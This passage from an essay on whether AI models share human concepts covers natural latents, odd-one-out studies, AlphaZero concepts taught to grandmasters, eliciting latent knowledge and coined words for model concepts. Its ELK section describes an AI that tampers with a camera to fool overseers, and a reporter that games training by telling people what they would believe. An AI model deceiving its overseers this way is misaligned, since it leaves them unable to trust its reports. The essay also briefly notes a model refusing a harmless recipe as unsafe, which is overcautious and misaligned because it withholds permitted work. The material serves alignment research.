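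So if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this is also the only case where this is guaranteed. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each is trivially a mediator. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

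Temperature is a good candidate for a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any small region reveals the temperature of the whole, and the molecules in two distant regions are otherwise nearly independent. Any model that fully explains what the two regions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

### Human concepts that may fail the conditions

Many useful concepts are not redundant. Suppose Alice and Bob know only the exercise and mood figures from the earlier survey. Alice thinks exercise and mood are connected because sleep affects both. Bob thinks exercise improves mood directly, so that 68% of people who exercise are in a good mood, compared with 32% of those who don't. Their predictions are identical. But whether someone exercises predicts how they slept with only 80% accuracy, so "sleeping well" is not a natural latent, and nothing in Bob's model corresponds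 to it. Like the earlier forecasters, Alice and Bob also disagree about what would happen if everyone exercised.

If a wristband and a bedside sensor each recorded sleep reliably, how well the person slept would be nearly a natural latent for the two recordings. Concepts are therefore most at risk when the evidence for them is weak or appears in only one place, such as a person's private reason for a single decision.

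The theorem also doesn't show that Bob uses Alice's concept. He could store the first 1,000 flips as a list and never calculate the coin's bias, even though the list determines it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition without proof.

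### Which object is the odd one out?

Psychologists study how people group objects by showing them three pictures and asking which is least like the others. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects with the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they found the two that produced the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer and counted the third as its choice. They then summarised the choices as dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", using 68 for people and 70 for the network.

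The overall pattern of similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 between people and the network. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or is for, while the network relied more on appearance or on a mixture of both. Other networks had the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

Even dimensions that seemed to match often differed in detail. One of the network's dimensions appeared to represent animals, but it was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some of cages and mesh. Standard interpretability methods had not exposed such problems. Heatmaps of the relevant parts of a picture and artificial pictures designed to maximise a dimension seemed to confirm the labels people had given the dimensions. The mismatch became clear only when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with the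 human ones.

They also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. Suppose the pictures show an apple, a tomato and a hammer. A person may reject the hammer because it isn't food, and a network may reject it because it isn't round. If a banana replaces the tomato, the person will still reject the hammer, but the network may now reject the apple.

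Language models seem closer to people. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models and from multimodal models, which also process images. They summarised the judgements with 66 dimensions, which people could interpret and which matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. They conclude that the models' representations share fundamental features with human ones but are not identical. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models matched human choices better than the other models.

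Evidence is mixed on whether models trained only on text use human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that these models' representations predict human judgements and resemble brain activity. But in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found that the models did not capture the parts of human concepts that concern the senses and movement.

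All this is weak evidence that accurate prediction requires human concepts, because people wrote the text the models learned from. A model that predicts human sentences has to learn how people group objects, even if another grouping would predict the objects themselves better. A system that learned without human examples would be a better test.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and it searches through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's activations, although its training included no human games. This supports the assumption that different learners in the same environment arrive at similar concepts. In *Bridging the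 human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to require advanced knowledge. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two:

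minimise the sum of |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along a weaker one. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so each direction captures as little irrelevant information as possible. Plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, use the reverse inequality.

Most of the resulting directions were of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught to a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For concepts that passed, brief training on examples could achieve as much as 10,000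 or more rounds of ordinary training.

The other filter checked for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test measures what is missing from human games, so an idea that grandmasters understood but rarely used could also pass.

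Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world title, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
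|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten a knight, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

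Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they were generally readier to look for counterintuitive moves, although players at this level do that routinely. The study compared the student networks with a group trained on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier.

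The study is still good evidence that a system can use ideas that are rare in human play but that experts can partly learn from examples. It is weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network had already learned. People might still be able to learn a concept that failed this filter, and some of the rejected directions may not have been real concepts.

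It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned new concepts or new ways of combining old ones, since provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, traces some of the differences to goals and resources. AlphaZero has no reason to win quickly, and its training assumes an opponent who plays as well as it does. People get tired, run out of time and try to exploit each other's mistakes. Two learners in the same environment may therefore find different concepts useful if their goals or limits differ.

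### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

Grandmasters could check AlphaZero's ideas by analysing the positions, but people who rely on a model's predictions about the world may have no such check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor must in some way represent the theft to forecast the picture.

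One remedy is to train a "reporter", an additional part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, and the translator would search these points for the diamond. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer as follows:

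| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and makes the camera show a picture of it | No | Yes |

If the training cases are all like the top two rows, both reporters fit them perfectly. If the people who label the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the other reporter does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

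This is why a difference in concepts matters for oversight. If the predictor used human concepts, a direct translator would only have to read the right variable, and training might well produce such a translator. The more the predictor's concepts differ from human ones, the more complicated the translation becomes, while simulating a person may remain relatively easy.

Natural latents offer only limited help here. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, and a camera and a scale are each wrong about its presence in one case in 1,000, independently. Either instrument leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence is very nearly a natural latent. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any model that explains why the two instruments agree leaves at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. But this limit is an average over all cases,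 so a translation that failed whenever someone tampered with the camera, and only then, would still be within it.

Researchers have tried to make training favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator normally uses only what a person could see, but it could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

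Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers measure temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The result covers agents that act optimally under every distribution shift, like those in Richens and Everitt's theorem. An agent may therefore have a correct causal model and still give false answers about it.

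The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but training may still be likely to produce one. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal computation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes telling a model during training how strong the oversight is and then, when people use it, asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could help if the model generalises from weaker evaluators to the ideal one, but the model might learn to simulate a slightly better-informed person, who could still be fooled by a new kind of tampering.

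### New words for machine concepts

If some of a model's concepts have no human equivalent, a translator will have nothing to translate them into. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for these concepts. They also want separate words for machine concepts that merely resemble human ones. For example, calling the neuron in the Amazon review network a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume it tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment.

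Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain it. The rest of the model stays the same, so its responses to prompts without the word don't change.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this on Gemma, a Google language model. Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to the model. One made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length, which it had never managed in their tests without the word. The other stood for variety, and it made Gemma's guesses much more varied when the model was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target.

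Hewitt and colleagues trained a third word to convey one of Gemma's concepts to people, using responses that Gemma itself had rated as good or bad. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often among the responses that Gemma rated lowest, so people could learn something about its standards from the word. But the effect was small. The "good" responses averaged 3.8 on Gemma's five-point scale, and the "not good" ones averaged 3.2.

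One objection to coining words for models' concepts is that the words will become unnecessary as models improve, because those concepts will converge with human ones. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models which surpass people are likely to widen the gap, and they point to AlphaZero's unusual ideas. Another objection is that people can describe any new concept in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but argue that a paragraph-long description is hard to combine with other ideas, whereas a word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" or "courthouse".

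The strongest argument for new words is that they help people avoid assuming that a model's concepts match familiar human ones. The experiments show that a new word can control a model, but not that it has the same meaning for people as for the model. Someone might use Gemma's word for "good" successfully in a hundred prompts and still be surprised by the result of the next one. The grandmasters made progress without any new words, though they had years of training in chess.

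### Does similar structure mean the same thing?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if a model and a person grouped objects in exactly the same way, this would not show what the model's internal states represent. They mainly criticize the interpretation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that says models are converging on the structure of reality itself. They don't object to the weaker claim that models develop similar and useful structures.

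The argument draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents a dog, and that the person mistakes the horse for one. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake. Comparing the state with a similar one in another system doesn't help, because the second system may have the same ambiguity.

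Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting, and that evolution determines this function. A neural network has no evolutionary history, but Landau and Keren cite Nicholas Shea's theory that learning can also give states a function. On this view, researchers need to find out which internal states a network uses, how they contribute to its successes and failures, and what later parts of the network do with them.

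In the vault, one of the predictor's internal states might be active whenever the diamond is there. If nobody tampered with the camera during training, that state could represent either the diamond or the image of a diamond. Suppose the predictor forecasts both the camera's video and the reading of a scale under the diamond. An experimenter could then test which one the state represents by switching it off. If the diamond disappears from the predicted video and the predicted weight falls too, the state probably represents the diamond. If only the predicted video changes, it more likely represents the image.
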